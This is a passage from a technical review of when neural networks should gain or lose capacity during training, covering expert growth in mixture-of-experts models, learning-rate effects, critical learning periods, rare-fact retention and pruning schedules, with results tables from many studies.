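Another reason to begin with few experts is that the router is untrained at first. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *EvoMoE*, trained a language model with 16 experts in each of 12 layers and found that the router sent most tokens to the same expert early on. The others took hundreds of steps to catch up. They therefore trained a single expert on every token at first, then copied it into several experts, setting a different random selection of weights to zero in each copy. The router initially sent each token to all the experts, then gradually to fewer.

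These networks did better than several other mixtures of experts on language modelling and translation, and reached the same translation quality 1.33 times as fast as one common design. They used both the shared expert and the gradual narrowing, so the results don't show how much growth contributed.

In *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, Park and Park (2025) also add experts early, but their aim is to find the right number. Their method, MASS, adds an expert only when an existing expert's gradients have become significantly larger than in recent steps, which suggests that the data are pushing it to change. The gradient must also be almost perpendicular to the expert's weights, which suggests that the change has little to do with what the expert already does.

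MASS then copies the expert. The copy receives the full update, while the original receives only the part that points along its existing weights, so the two differ immediately. A penalty discourages the router from treating them alike. To check whether an added expert is useful, MASS switches it off and measures the loss. It removes an expert that doesn't help, and stops growing after a set number of failures or when it reaches a maximum size.

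Growth can happen only in the first 10% of training steps. Park and Park's reasons are that a fixed set of experts makes the rest of training more stable and that the checks take compute.

The tests of MASS used small problems. On artificial sequences, a one-layer transformer grown with MASS ended with 12.4 experts on average, close to the 15 beyond which fixed networks gained little from more experts. It did as well as or better than the best fixed networks. On five language tasks, using a pretrained BERT model, MASS ended with an average of 9.5 to 12.7 experts, depending on the task, and had the highest average accuracy. On four image datasets, using a pretrained vision transformer, its average accuracy was 72.8%, the same as that of the best fixed network, which had 6 experts.

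These results don't contradict the case for adding experts late in a long run. Apart from the test on artificial sequences, Park and Park adapted pretrained models to small datasets. In that setting, the whole dataset is available from the start and a few extra experts barely slow training. MASS can save a developer from training many fixed networks to find the right number of experts. Park and Park did not test whether growth should stop after 10% of a run that trains on trillions of new tokens.

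### New experts for new kinds of text

Adding experts as data arrive is an older idea than Jin and colleagues' work, but it began as a way to address a different problem. A network trained on one kind of text and then another tends to forget the first. In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a mixture of experts on English web pages and Wikipedia, then on text in other languages, and finally on online conversations, for 500,000 steps each. The largest version, with 1.9 billion active parameters, grew from 16 experts to 28 and then 32, with two active for each token.

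Chen, Zhou and colleagues made new experts by copying trained ones, since random weights worked poorly. They suggest that randomly initialised experts send gradients of the wrong size and direction to the rest of the network. In Jin and colleagues' work, however, random weights did as well as copies. Chen, Zhou and colleagues then froze the old experts and their router entries so that later text could not overwrite them. They also penalised the network when its outputs differed from those it gave before growth.

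That penalty mattered at least as much as the extra experts. In a small version, a network with 4 experts throughout scored 5.93 out of 100 on TriviaQA after training on all three kinds of text without the penalty, and 6.96 with it. Growing from 4 to 7 to 10 experts, with the penalty and the old experts frozen, raised the score only to 7.06. Growing from 4 to 5 to 6 gave 5.82, lower than the fixed network without the penalty.

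The larger network retained much more of its translation ability than a fixed mixture of experts trained on the same sequence, scoring 19.2 against 7.0 on a standard measure of translation quality. But it still forgot much of what it had learned from English text. Its TriviaQA score was 33.7 after the English stage, 26.8 after the other languages and 20.2 after the conversations. The fixed network finished slightly higher, at 21.8. Chen, Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fixed network having many more experts while it trained on the English text, which is the most useful for answering trivia questions.

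## Whether early capacity matters more than late capacity, and why

Chen, Zhou and colleagues' explanation for their trivia scores holds only if capacity present early in training matters more than the same capacity added later. The most direct test is to grow the same network at different points in training and change nothing else.

### Moving only the growth time

Jin and colleagues ran this test on a network with 1.1 billion active parameters. They doubled its experts from 16 to 32 per layer after 25%, 50% or 75% of 1.92 trillion tokens. The runs matched on tokens and final size, and also on FLOPs because each token always used 8 experts. The learning rate stayed constant until the last 10% of training, well after the latest growth step.

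| Extra 16 experts added | Loss | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.065 | 27.5% | 11.9% | 51.3% |
| After 25% | 1.069 | 27.0% | 10.8% | 52.6% |
| After 50% | 1.071 | 26.5% | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| After 75% | 1.076 | 24.9% | 10.1% | 50.3% |
| Never | above 1.076 | 22.6% | 9.1% | 45.0% |

The later the extra experts were added, the higher the final loss, but the first quarter of training was not especially important. Going without the extra experts for the first quarter raised the loss by 0.004, the second quarter added 0.002 and the third added 0.005. The 0.004 increase also includes any lasting harm from the growth step, which the fixed network never went through. The TriviaQA score fell by about half a point for each of the first two quarters without the extra experts, 1.6 points for the third and 2.4 for the last. These are single runs, so the small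 differences may be partly chance.

Yu and colleagues found something similar when they doubled the width of a mixture of experts halfway through training. When they broke the symmetry, the grown networks achieved 85% to 91% of the fixed large networks' reduction in loss, measured against the network that never grew. Having the extra width for only the second half of training was therefore enough to get most of the reduction. They also report that the grown networks did better than the fixed large ones on downstream tests, despite their slightly higher loss.

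This doesn't prove that capacity matters more late than early. Training time with extra capacity may have diminishing returns, so that the first part of it helps most whenever it comes, and in a growth experiment it always comes at the end. Distinguishing these explanations would require a network that has the extra capacity early and then loses it, as in dense-then-sparse training.

Waiting until 75% of the way through training to double the experts saved Jin and colleagues only about 1.5% of the training time, because one doubling adds only about 2% to the time per step at this model size. According to the scaling law for mixtures of experts, training 1.5% longer would lower the loss by less than 0.001, while waiting raised it by 0.011.

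### When the small stage uses less compute

Adding layers or dense width later in training frees compute for more tokens, so an experiment that gives every run the same total compute has to let the number of tokens vary along with the timing of growth.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, started with a 20-layer mixture of experts that had 3 billion total and 0.7 billion active parameters. They doubled its depth by placing a copy of each layer after the original, which gave 6 billion total and 1.0 billion active parameters. They did this at a different point in each of eight runs, always before the learning rate began to fall, and trained each run until it had used the same total FLOPs as a fixed 6-billion-parameter network. Judging by the number of steps, the runs grown up to 71% of the way through training matched the fixed run's compute to within about 5%.

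The accuracy below is the average of the MMLU score and the mean score on six other multiple-choice tests. The last column averages the final six measurements to reduce noise. The smaller fixed network is the one that never grew, measured when it had used about as much compute as the others.

| Compute used before growth | Final accuracy | Average of last six |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 6 billion | 45.9% | 45.8% |
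| 12% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| 24% | 48.5% | 47.4% |
| 36% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| 48% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| 59% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| 71% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| About 80% | 47.0% | 45.7% |
| About 90% | 46.1% | 45.4% (last four) |
| Fixed, 3 billion | 45.0% | 44.0% |

Networks that grew between 12% and 71% of the way through training did better than both fixed networks on both measures. Growing a quarter of the way through was slightly better than growing halfway through, but the differences are smaller than the noise. The score on one test, a set of yes/no questions, sometimes changed by 14 points between measurements 2,000 steps apart, enough to shift the combined accuracy by more than a point.

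The very late runs lost their advantage because little compute remained for the larger network. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend using at least about as much compute after growth as before it. They also note that training loss stayed relatively high after late growth even though accuracy recovered quickly, so comparing losses would probably favour earlier growth more. Timing may have mattered little partly because active parameters rose by only 42%, whereas a network that grows eightfold has much less of its final capacity early in training.

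Few other experiments vary when the network grows while holding compute equal. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues did so, and found that the exact time hardly mattered between halfway and about four-fifths of the way through training. Both studies added layers. There seems to be no comparable test of widening a dense network.

An older kind of evidence comes from image classifiers that see the same pictures many times. *Gradual Capacity Growth for Sparse Network Discovery* (2025) starts with few connections and adds more during training. In one test on CIFAR-10, the network grew every 5 epochs, every 10 epochs, or only when it had stopped improving. Waiting longer gave better accuracy at first, but the differences were very small after a long final stage of training. In such a test, connections added late have plenty of time to train.

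### The learning rate at the time of growth

If growth comes late, the new parameters may start learning just as the learning rate falls. This is why Bu's language model could still catch up with the fixed network when it grew about 80% of the way through a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but failed to with a cosine schedule when it grew about 50% of the way through or later. An image classifier showed the same pattern, except that with the cosine schedule it failed only when it grew at about 70% or later.

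For any given growth time, the network lacked the same layers for the same share of training under both schedules, so lost capacity can't explain why only one schedule worked.

A rough way to measure what the new layers had left is to add up the learning rate over every step and find the share that comes after growth. For a cosine schedule, leaving out the short warmup, growth at a fraction t of the run leaves

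1 − t − sin(πt)/π

of the total. The other schedule held the rate constant until the last 20% of the run, and the table assumes that it then fell in a straight line.

| Growth time | Left with warmup-stable-decay | Left with cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 60% | 34% | 10% |
| 70% | 22% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |

Under the cosine schedule, the language model caught up when 30% of the run's total learning rate remained after growth, but not when 18% remained. Under the other schedule, it caught up when 22% remained. Bu's accounts differ on growth 80% of the way through training, when 11% remained. One says the network caught up, and another says it could not do so well because the learning rate had already started to fall. The language model therefore seems to have needed about a fifth of the total learning rate to remain after growth, under either schedule.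 The image classifier needed less, somewhere between 4% and 10%.

Bu also derived a formula for how far a grown network should end up behind a fixed one. Like Dwivedi and colleagues' limit, it depends mainly on the share of the total learning rate used before growth, multiplied by the difference between the best losses of the two sizes. The formula correctly implies that a high learning rate early and a low one late is a bad schedule for growth, but it greatly overstates how far behind a network ends up when it starts small. In Bu's long runs, the share used before growth was over 0.8, and a network with no layers can't come close to the loss of one with 12, so the formula predicts a large gap. The measured gap was under 0.5%. The formula relies on the average loss over the whole run, so it probably gives too much weight to a poor start from which the network later recovers.

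The learning rate may also need to change as the network grows. *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) grew language models up to 8 billion parameters. With the same peak learning rate at every size, the grown models matched the loss of independently trained models with 26% fewer FLOPs. Lowering the peak as the model grew, from 0.0015 at 1 billion parameters to 0.0003 at 8 billion, increased the reduction to 31%. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore make a small early network look worse than it is.

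The learning rate does not explain everything, though. Jin and colleagues kept it constant until well after their latest growth step, and delaying growth still raised the loss.

### Fewer updates for the new parameters

New parameters also get fewer training steps than old ones. If this were the only problem, a fixed amount of training after growth would close the gap. Bu's networks needed about 16 billion tokens to catch up, whether they grew early or late. In a longer run, a network could therefore grow at a later fraction of training without losing anything, although Bu trained on repeated text, which makes catching up easier.

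Added experts take longer to help because each one trains on only some of the tokens. *InfiX-V1* (2026), InfiX AI's report on a mixture of experts that grew in four steps, compared two ways of enlarging a network with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. Sending each token to more of the existing experts lowered the loss immediately, with the largest gain from the first two extra experts. Adding new experts while sending each token to the same number of experts took much longer to help. Going from 64 to 128 experts eventually lowered the loss more than going from 64 to 80, but the gain took more training to appear. The report concludes that developers should train on enough tokens after each addition for the new experts to learn.

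Experts added late can get far less training than those present from the start. In Jin and colleagues' main run, 64 of the final 128 experts in each layer were added for the last 550 billion tokens. If the router spread tokens evenly, each of these experts trained on about 34 billion tokens, against 120 billion for an expert in the fixed network. Each of the original 8 experts trained on about 710 billion, because all 8 processed every one of the first 452 billion tokens.

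Even so, 34 billion tokens is about twice what Bu's new layers needed, and the grown network still ended with a loss 0.023 higher than the fixed network's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different networks, but it suggests that a shortage of updates is not the whole reason. New units can also learn slowly because their gradients are weak, as Lillo and Cheney found, in which case counting their updates overstates how much they learned.

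### Whether early training settles the outcome

Another possibility is that early training commits a network in ways that parameters added later cannot undo. People who argue for this often cite critical learning periods, stretches of early training when a temporary problem does permanent damage. The term comes from biology, where, for example, a kitten with one eye covered early in life may never see properly with that eye.

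#### Poor data early in training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. They shrank each picture from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After some number of epochs, they switched to the clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. If the switch came after the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear pictures. They also tried blurring the pictures for just 40 epochs at different points. This did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or no harm late in training.

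The type of problem mattered too. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting damage. Replacing the pictures with random noise caused some, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues argue that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist.

These experiments are weak evidence about growth because the network had its full capacity throughout and lacked good data instead. A small network trained on good data may learn only the coarser patterns, but it does not learn anything false about the data. In the experiments, the parameters that had adapted to blurred pictures also had to change, whereas growth adds parameters that have not adapted to anything.

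#### Restarting the learning rate

The damage is also less permanent than it first appeared. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment with ResNet-18, another image classifier. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, so a network that switched to clear pictures after 140 epochs had to relearn at about 1.4% of the original rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch, the network nearly matched one trained only on clear pictures.

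Pawlak also tried a related problem, in which the network trains first on only 1,000 pictures and then on the full set. Resetting the learning rate closed that gap completely, and higher rates after the switch generally gave better results. Restarting at 0.001 when the schedule would have set a higher rate widened the gap.

This can be true even though Achille and colleagues found that a critical period also occurs with a constant learning rate, which means a falling rate can't be the only cause. A constant rate doesn't give the network the extra push that a reset does, and weights that have settled into a poor solution may need that push to leave it.

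Fully resetting the learning rate in a growing network may also disturb what the small network learned, so Yu and colleagues raised the rate only for the new parameters.

Good average performance can also hide lasting damage. When Pawlak blurred only some of the ten classes of picture, the network later mistook pictures from the clean classes for pictures from the blurred ones, and resetting the rate helped less. A grown network may likewise match a fixed one on average but do worse on some kinds of material.

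#### Competition between old and new parameters

An experiment by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, is closer to growth. Their network has two parallel chains of layers, A and B, whose outputs are added together. It has no activation functions, so they could write equations for how it learns. The task has several features, each with a certain strength.

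Suppose one feature has a strength of 10. The contributions of chains A and B must add up to 10, and each chain learns in proportion to the part still missing. If B is frozen at the start, A gradually supplies the whole 10, so B has nothing left to learn once it unfreezes. If both learn from the start, they share the feature.

In simulations, freezing chain B for the first 150 epochs led chain A to learn every feature. Freezing B from epoch 750 to 900 changed nothing, because both chains had already learned their parts. Freezing it in between affected only the features that neither chain had learned yet. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it can't have been the cause.

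Late parameters can therefore go unused because the earlier ones have already learned the task. The earlier parameters had enough capacity to learn it alone, but a small network that needs to grow lacks that capacity.

In another of their simulations, which fits that case better, Kleinman and colleagues permanently prevented A from learning one feature and froze B for the first 200 epochs. Once B was free to learn, it learned only that feature. By analogy, parameters added late may do little of what a small network already does well, but they can still learn what it could not. A linear network is very different from a language model, so the simulation illustrates how late capacity can be useful but doesn't measure how useful it is.

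They also found that training on one task first can harm performance on a later one, if features from the first task explain the new data just well enough to be kept. The harm was again greater in deeper networks.

#### What settles in a language model

Some structure does settle as language models train. Wang, Ding and colleagues measured the average size of the expert weights in each layer. All layers started out the same, but after about 4,000 steps the weights were larger in later layers than in earlier ones, and they stayed that way. Placing a copy of each layer next to the original preserves this pattern, but stacking a copy of the whole network on top of itself breaks it, because the first layer's small weights then follow the last layer's large ones.

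How much the order mattered depended on when the network grew. When it grew after 2,000 steps, the two orders gave similar accuracy 14,000 steps later (40.1% for stacking and 40.7% for adjacent copies). When it grew after 24,000 steps, stacking reached 42.2% after another 16,000 steps and adjacent copies reached 45.7%. The results began to differ at about the point where the small network had used the compute that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for its size.

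This is the best evidence that growth gets harder as a network settles, but it is mixed. *InfiX-V1* found no clear gain from adjacent copies, although its layers alternate between two types of attention and adjacent copies break that pattern. Bu also found almost no difference between the two orders. Even if growth does get harder, the problem has a simple solution and doesn't mean that the network needed more capacity early on.

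### Rare facts in text that does not repeat

When text does not repeat, anything that the small network fails to learn from a document may be lost for good.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what small networks fail to learn. They began with a simple model that learns a mixture of common and rare tasks. Each task consists of several features, and a feature's value is its strength multiplied by how often the task occurs. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

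Suppose that a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and that each task has three features with strengths of 1, 0.25 and 0.11. If a feature's value is its strength times its task's share of the data, the common task's features have values of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.15. A network with room for two features uses both for the common task. A network with room for three also learns the rare task's best feature, before the common task's third. The smaller network could represent the rare feature, but more data would not help, because the common task would displace it again.

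Huang and colleagues then looked at how this happens during training. The more a network still gets wrong on common tasks, the stronger the updates from those tasks are. A small network never learns the common tasks completely, so their updates stay strong and overwrite what it learned from the last rare example. A large network learns them nearly completely, so their updates become weak and it still retains what it learned from one rare example when the next one arrives.

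To test this, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples at once, keeping the total the same. Small networks learned the task briefly after each batch and then lost it, while large ones retained enough for the next batch to add to.

The same pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The training text included made-up tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Models also learned less well when the same number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often happened to push along or against the direction needed for the task, while in one with 1 billion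 parameters the updates were almost unrelated to that direction.

Huang and colleagues trained only networks of fixed size, so these claims about growth are inferences. After growth, a network can still learn a rare skill that keeps appearing in the data, though from fewer examples. But if a fact appears in only one document, and the network processed that document while it was small, it either never stored the fact or soon overwrote it, and the new parameters never train on it.

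Jin and colleagues' results allow a rough check. If the model never recovered what it needed the extra experts to learn from text processed before growth, the benefit of adding them should be proportional to the share of text processed afterwards. Growing at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training would then give 75%, 50% and 25% of the benefit of having 32 experts throughout.

| Test | Growth at 25% | Growth at 50% | Growth at 75% |
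|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if early facts are lost | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 52% | 35% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 79% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 122% | 140% | 86% |

Natural Questions comes close to the expected shares. TriviaQA lies above them, perhaps because the answers to many trivia questions appear in many documents, so the network encounters them again after growth. For GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning rather than facts, there is no sign that early capacity matters. This fits the idea that late growth most harms knowledge that does not recur. But the absolute differences are small, and in Jin and colleagues' main run, where the network started with only 8 experts, the GSM8K score also fell well behind.

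A direct test would insert made-up facts at known points in the training text, then test a grown network and a fixed one on them. If this explanation is right, the grown network should do worse on facts from before growth and about equally well on facts from after it. None of the studies that varied the time of growth ran this test.

Developers can work around the problem by changing the order of the training text. *InfiX-V1* used more text on rare subjects each time the network gained experts, to give the new experts something to specialize in. Repeating some of the early text after growth should also help. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a network more examples of a rare task may teach it the task more efficiently than making the network larger.

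## Starting large and removing capacity

Growth experiments always end with the extra capacity in place. A network that starts large and then shrinks has extra capacity only early in training, so it should do well if early capacity matters most.

### Two schedules with the same cost

The grown network in the first section had 2 billion parameters for the first 100 billion tokens and 8 billion for the next 100 billion. Reversing the order gives a network that starts with 8 billion parameters and shrinks to 2 billion. Both runs process 200 billion tokens and use 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but the grown network ends four times as large.

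This makes their final losses hard to compare. Under the illustrative scaling law, the size term is 0.20 for 8 billion parameters and 0.32 for 2 billion. The shrunk network's final loss would probably be about 0.12 higher even if its early capacity had been just as useful as the other network's late capacity. A clean test must also compare networks of the same final size, which takes two more schedules. The table lists each schedule's parameter count, in billions, during each quarter of the run.

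| Schedule | First quarter | Second | Third | Last | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Small in the middle | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Shrunk | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large in the middle | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

All four schedules use the same tokens and compute. The first two end at the same size and differ only in whether they have the extra capacity in the first quarter or the third, and the last two differ in the same way. But the schedules with a different size in the middle change size twice, and each change can do some harm. That harm could hide a benefit of early capacity or be mistaken for one.

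A developer who wants a small final model could also train a 2-billion-parameter model from the start, on 500 billion tokens for the same compute. Under the illustrative law, this model has a loss of 2.17, compared with 2.22 for a model of the same size trained on 200 billion tokens. Starting large is worthwhile only if it lowers the small model's final loss by more than about 0.05.

### Click prediction on drifting data

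Du, Bhushanam and colleagues (2021) ran three of these four schedules in *Alternate Model Growth and Pruning for Efficient Training of Recommendation Systems*. Their models predict whether a person will click on an item. The training examples come from successive days, and the model processes each one only once. The data drift because people's interests change.

Pruning shrank the network by removing 70% of its weights, a sparsity of 70%. Every schedule except the fixed one kept the network sparse for 40% of the training examples and used 32% fewer FLOPs than the fixed network. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate could not have put late capacity at a disadvantage.

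| Schedule | Final size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Full | 78.66% |
| Sparse, then full | Full | 78.58% |
| Full, sparse, full | Full | 78.58% |
| Full, then sparse | 30% of weights | 78.61% |
| Full, sparse, full, sparse, full | Full | 78.64% |

In the clean comparison, between the second and third rows, the network that shrank did slightly better than the one that grew, despite ending smaller. That is weak evidence that early capacity matters more. But Du, Bhushanam and colleagues treat only relative differences above 0.1% as significant, and none of these differences exceeds that, so the two networks tie. The researchers also didn't train a full-size network on 32% fewer examples, so the results don't show that any of the schedules was a good use of compute.

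They also have other reasons to believe that early capacity matters. An 80% sparse version of a large commercial model began with a loss more than 0.225% above the full-size model's, measured on the next stretch of unseen examples. In a separate test on the public data, they gave the network between 10% and 90% of its capacity for the first tenth of the examples and its full capacity after that. The network was more accurate at the end when it started with more capacity.

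Both tests train the networks on the same number of examples rather than with the same amount of compute. This favours the larger network, and the networks that started smaller used up to 9% less compute. The comparison is still fair for a company whose examples arrive at a fixed pace.

Late capacity mattered too. The sparse commercial model fell further behind as the data drifted, probably because the removed weights included some that it later needed. Du, Bhushanam and colleagues therefore kept the sparse stages short and chose again which neurons to remove after each full-size stage. They also wanted to end at full size because the model keeps learning from live data. On the commercial model, their schedule had the lowest loss of the four that changed the model's size, within 0.084% of the fixed model's, with 15.3% fewer FLOPs.

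### Pruning image classifiers during training

Researchers studying sparse image classifiers usually fix the final sparsity in advance, so networks that start at different sizes end at the same size. The simplest way to start large is gradual magnitude pruning, which involves training the full network and removing the smallest weights a few at a time.

In *AC/DC*, Peste, Iofinova and colleagues alternate between full-size and sparse training. In their ImageNet tests, the network trained at full size for 10 epochs, then switched between sparse and full every 5 epochs. Each sparse phase kept only the largest weights, and each full phase restored the others, starting them at zero. After a last full phase of 10 epochs, the network stayed sparse for the final 15, so it spent half of the 100 epochs at each size.

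The alternative is to stay sparse throughout training but keep changing which connections the network uses. Methods such as RigL regularly remove some weak connections and add the same number elsewhere. The table compares both approaches on ResNet-50 with 90% of the weights removed by the end of training. The figures come from Peste and colleagues and from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*. The full-size networks in the two papers reached almost the same accuracy as each other.

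| Method | Size at the start | Accuracy | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size throughout | Full | 76.8% | 1.00 |
| Gradual pruning | Full | 73.9% | 0.56 |
| AC/DC | Full | 75.0% | 0.58 |
| Same 10% of connections throughout | 10% | 67.7% | 0.24 |
| RigL | 10% | 73.0% | 0.25 |
| RigL, trying more connections | 10% | 73.8% | 0.25 |
| The same, trained twice as long | 10% | 75.5% | 0.50 |

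Starting large appears to help a lot compared with keeping the same 10% of connections throughout training, but both methods that start at full size use more than twice the compute. The advantage disappears when a network that can change its connections gets a similar amount. Trained twice as long, that network beat both methods with fewer FLOPs, though it relied on extra passes over the same images. AC/DC improved to 75.6% when it distributed the remaining weights differently and kept the first and last layers full, so the two approaches seem about equal.

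*GraNet* combines the two approaches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Training via Boosting Pruning Plasticity with Neuroregeneration*, prune gradually but also replace some connections at each step, so that the network can recover from removing the wrong ones. They report that on ImageNet, a version that started partly sparse beat several methods that started at full size, without training for longer.

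In *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025), GraNet started translation models with half of their connections and ended with 5%. On the largest of three translation datasets, it scored 22.5 on a standard measure of quality, compared with 20.7 for RigL, which kept 5% throughout, and 25.2 for the full network. Plain gradual pruning scored almost the same as GraNet, so most of GraNet's gain over RigL in this test came from starting larger, which also used more compute.

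### How many connections a network tries

A larger start may help because it gives training more connections to choose from. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that what matters is how many connections a network tries over the whole run, not how many it has at once. They call this in-time over-parameterization. For example, a layer with a million possible connections might use 100,000 at a time. If it replaces 30,000 of them with untried ones 20 times, it will have tried 700,000 by the end.

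Trying a new connection helps only if it trains long enough to have a chance of surviving the next removal. When Liu, Yin and colleagues replaced connections too often, some sparse networks went through every possible connection and still did much worse than networks whose connections never changed. With longer training and less frequent changes, sparse networks eventually beat the full-size ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Longer training alone did not explain the gain, because accuracy was much lower when the researchers stopped changing connections after the usual training time but trained for just as long overall.

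A small network can try the same connections as a large one later in training, which is an argument against the need for early capacity. The argument applies best when data repeat, because removing a connection also removes what it learned, and its replacement can relearn that only if the network sees the same material again.

It may also explain the results of *Gradual Capacity Growth for Sparse Network Discovery*, which starts with 2% of a ResNet-50's connections and only ever adds more. The growth time hardly mattered in that study. With 10% of the connections, the grown network reached 71.0% on ImageNet, 2 points below RigL. With 20%, it reached 73.2%, while RigL reached 75.1%. A network that never removes connections tries only the ones it ends with, so the 10% network tried 10% of all possible connections, while the RigL version that tried more connections tried 83%.

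The study itself gives a similar explanation, that growth alone cannot drop early connections that turn out to be less useful. The smaller start could also be responsible, since the RigL network began with five times as many connections. On CIFAR, though, the grown networks overtook RigL as they became denser, with about the same total number of weight updates for each method.

Large networks did help in choosing which connections to keep. On CIFAR-10, repeatedly training a full network and pruning it kept accuracy close to its best with about 15% of the connections, while the grown network needed about 40% to match that accuracy. But the repeated pruning took more than twice as much compute.

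### What shrinking discards

Peste and colleagues gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 images random labels, trained a network without data augmentation, and tracked how it classified those images. The network increasingly memorized the wrong labels during the full-size phases but tended to return to the correct ones during the sparse phases, particularly early in training and at 95% sparsity. Learning a wrong label requires memorizing a single example, much like learning a fact that appears in one document, so early capacity may do little for rare facts if the network loses that capacity before training ends.

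Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, found that the optimiser affects how much a network forgets as it shrinks. They trained small networks on five kinds of simple images, then on a stream in which two of those kinds were common and a third was rare. Their method kept removing neurons that the next layer barely used. With Adam, which scales each weight's update by the usual size of its gradient, the shrinking network ended 1.0 to 1.2 points more accurate than one that stayed at full size, while using 24% to 60% as much compute per step. With plain gradient descent, it matched the full-size network on the common kinds but did worse on the rare one.

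Switching neurons off but storing their weights, so they could be restored when needed, preserved more of the rare material in every setting. The gain was 3.8 to 4.6 points with Adam and 1.2 to 2.2 points with plain gradient descent.

### Shrinking language models

Zhang and colleagues also shrank language models during pretraining, starting with half of their connections and ending with between 5% and 30%. They compared these with models that stayed at the final size throughout. Both kinds kept changing which connections they used. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text for two of the four final sizes.

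| Parameters before pruning | Connections at the end | Final size throughout | Shrunk from half | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 30% | 28.12 | 27.62 | 26.56 |
| 60 million | 10% | 33.03 | 31.42 | 26.56 |
| 130 million | 30% | 20.10 | 19.85 | 19.27 |
| 130 million | 10% | 23.71 | 22.51 | 19.27 |
| 1 billion | 30% | 14.53 | 15.41 | 14.62 |

Shrinking lowered the loss of the two smaller models by up to 0.05, but those runs also used more compute. It raised the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by about 0.06, despite the extra compute. This increase may reflect unstable training more than the value of early capacity, because plain gradual pruning gave a perplexity of 31.8 at that size, more than twice the full network's.

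Restoring connections during training can by itself destabilise a language model. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced sudden rises in loss to Adam's running averages, which start from zero for the new connections. With Adam's usual settings, the average gradient starts at a tenth of its normal size, but the estimate Adam divides it by starts at about a thirtieth. The first update can then be roughly three times as large as normal. They prevent this by warming up the optimiser for the new connections.

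In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a matched test in a larger model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. They compared it with models of the pruned size trained from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tests for five pruning methods.

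| What pruning removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Width (Minitron method) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Width (FLAP method) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers and width | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Every pruned model beat the one trained on only 50 billion tokens, so they kept something useful from the large model. Results were mixed against the model trained on 250 billion tokens, and this comparison favours pruning because it matches tokens but not FLOPs. Training the large model and then the pruned one took about 1.6 times as much compute as training the small model throughout. That much compute would have trained a 4.5-billion-parameter model on about 405 billion tokens.

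Removing individual weights does not always speed up training. On the hardware that Xu and colleagues used, a model with half of its weights set to zero trained no faster than the full one, so their two runs took about the same time. Both runs used 250 billion tokens and ended at the same size, and the one that started large did better by 0.9 points. But the model trained sparse from scratch apparently kept the same connections throughout, which was the weakest way to train a sparse image classifier.

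The advantage of starting large also shrank with heavier pruning. When Xu and colleagues removed about 81% of the parameters, the pruned model did no better on some tests than a small model trained from scratch on the last 50 billion tokens. Nearly all the benefit of training the large model on the first 200 billion tokens was lost.

The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model pruned from a 31-billion-parameter one. The pruned model outperformed two other 8-billion-parameter models with much less training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

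No published study seems to have shrunk a language model partway through pretraining and compared it, at equal FLOPs and final size, with both a fixed model and one that has its large stage later. For language models, the evidence on early capacity therefore still comes mainly from experiments that vary when the model grows.

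## Reusing a trained model's weights in a larger model

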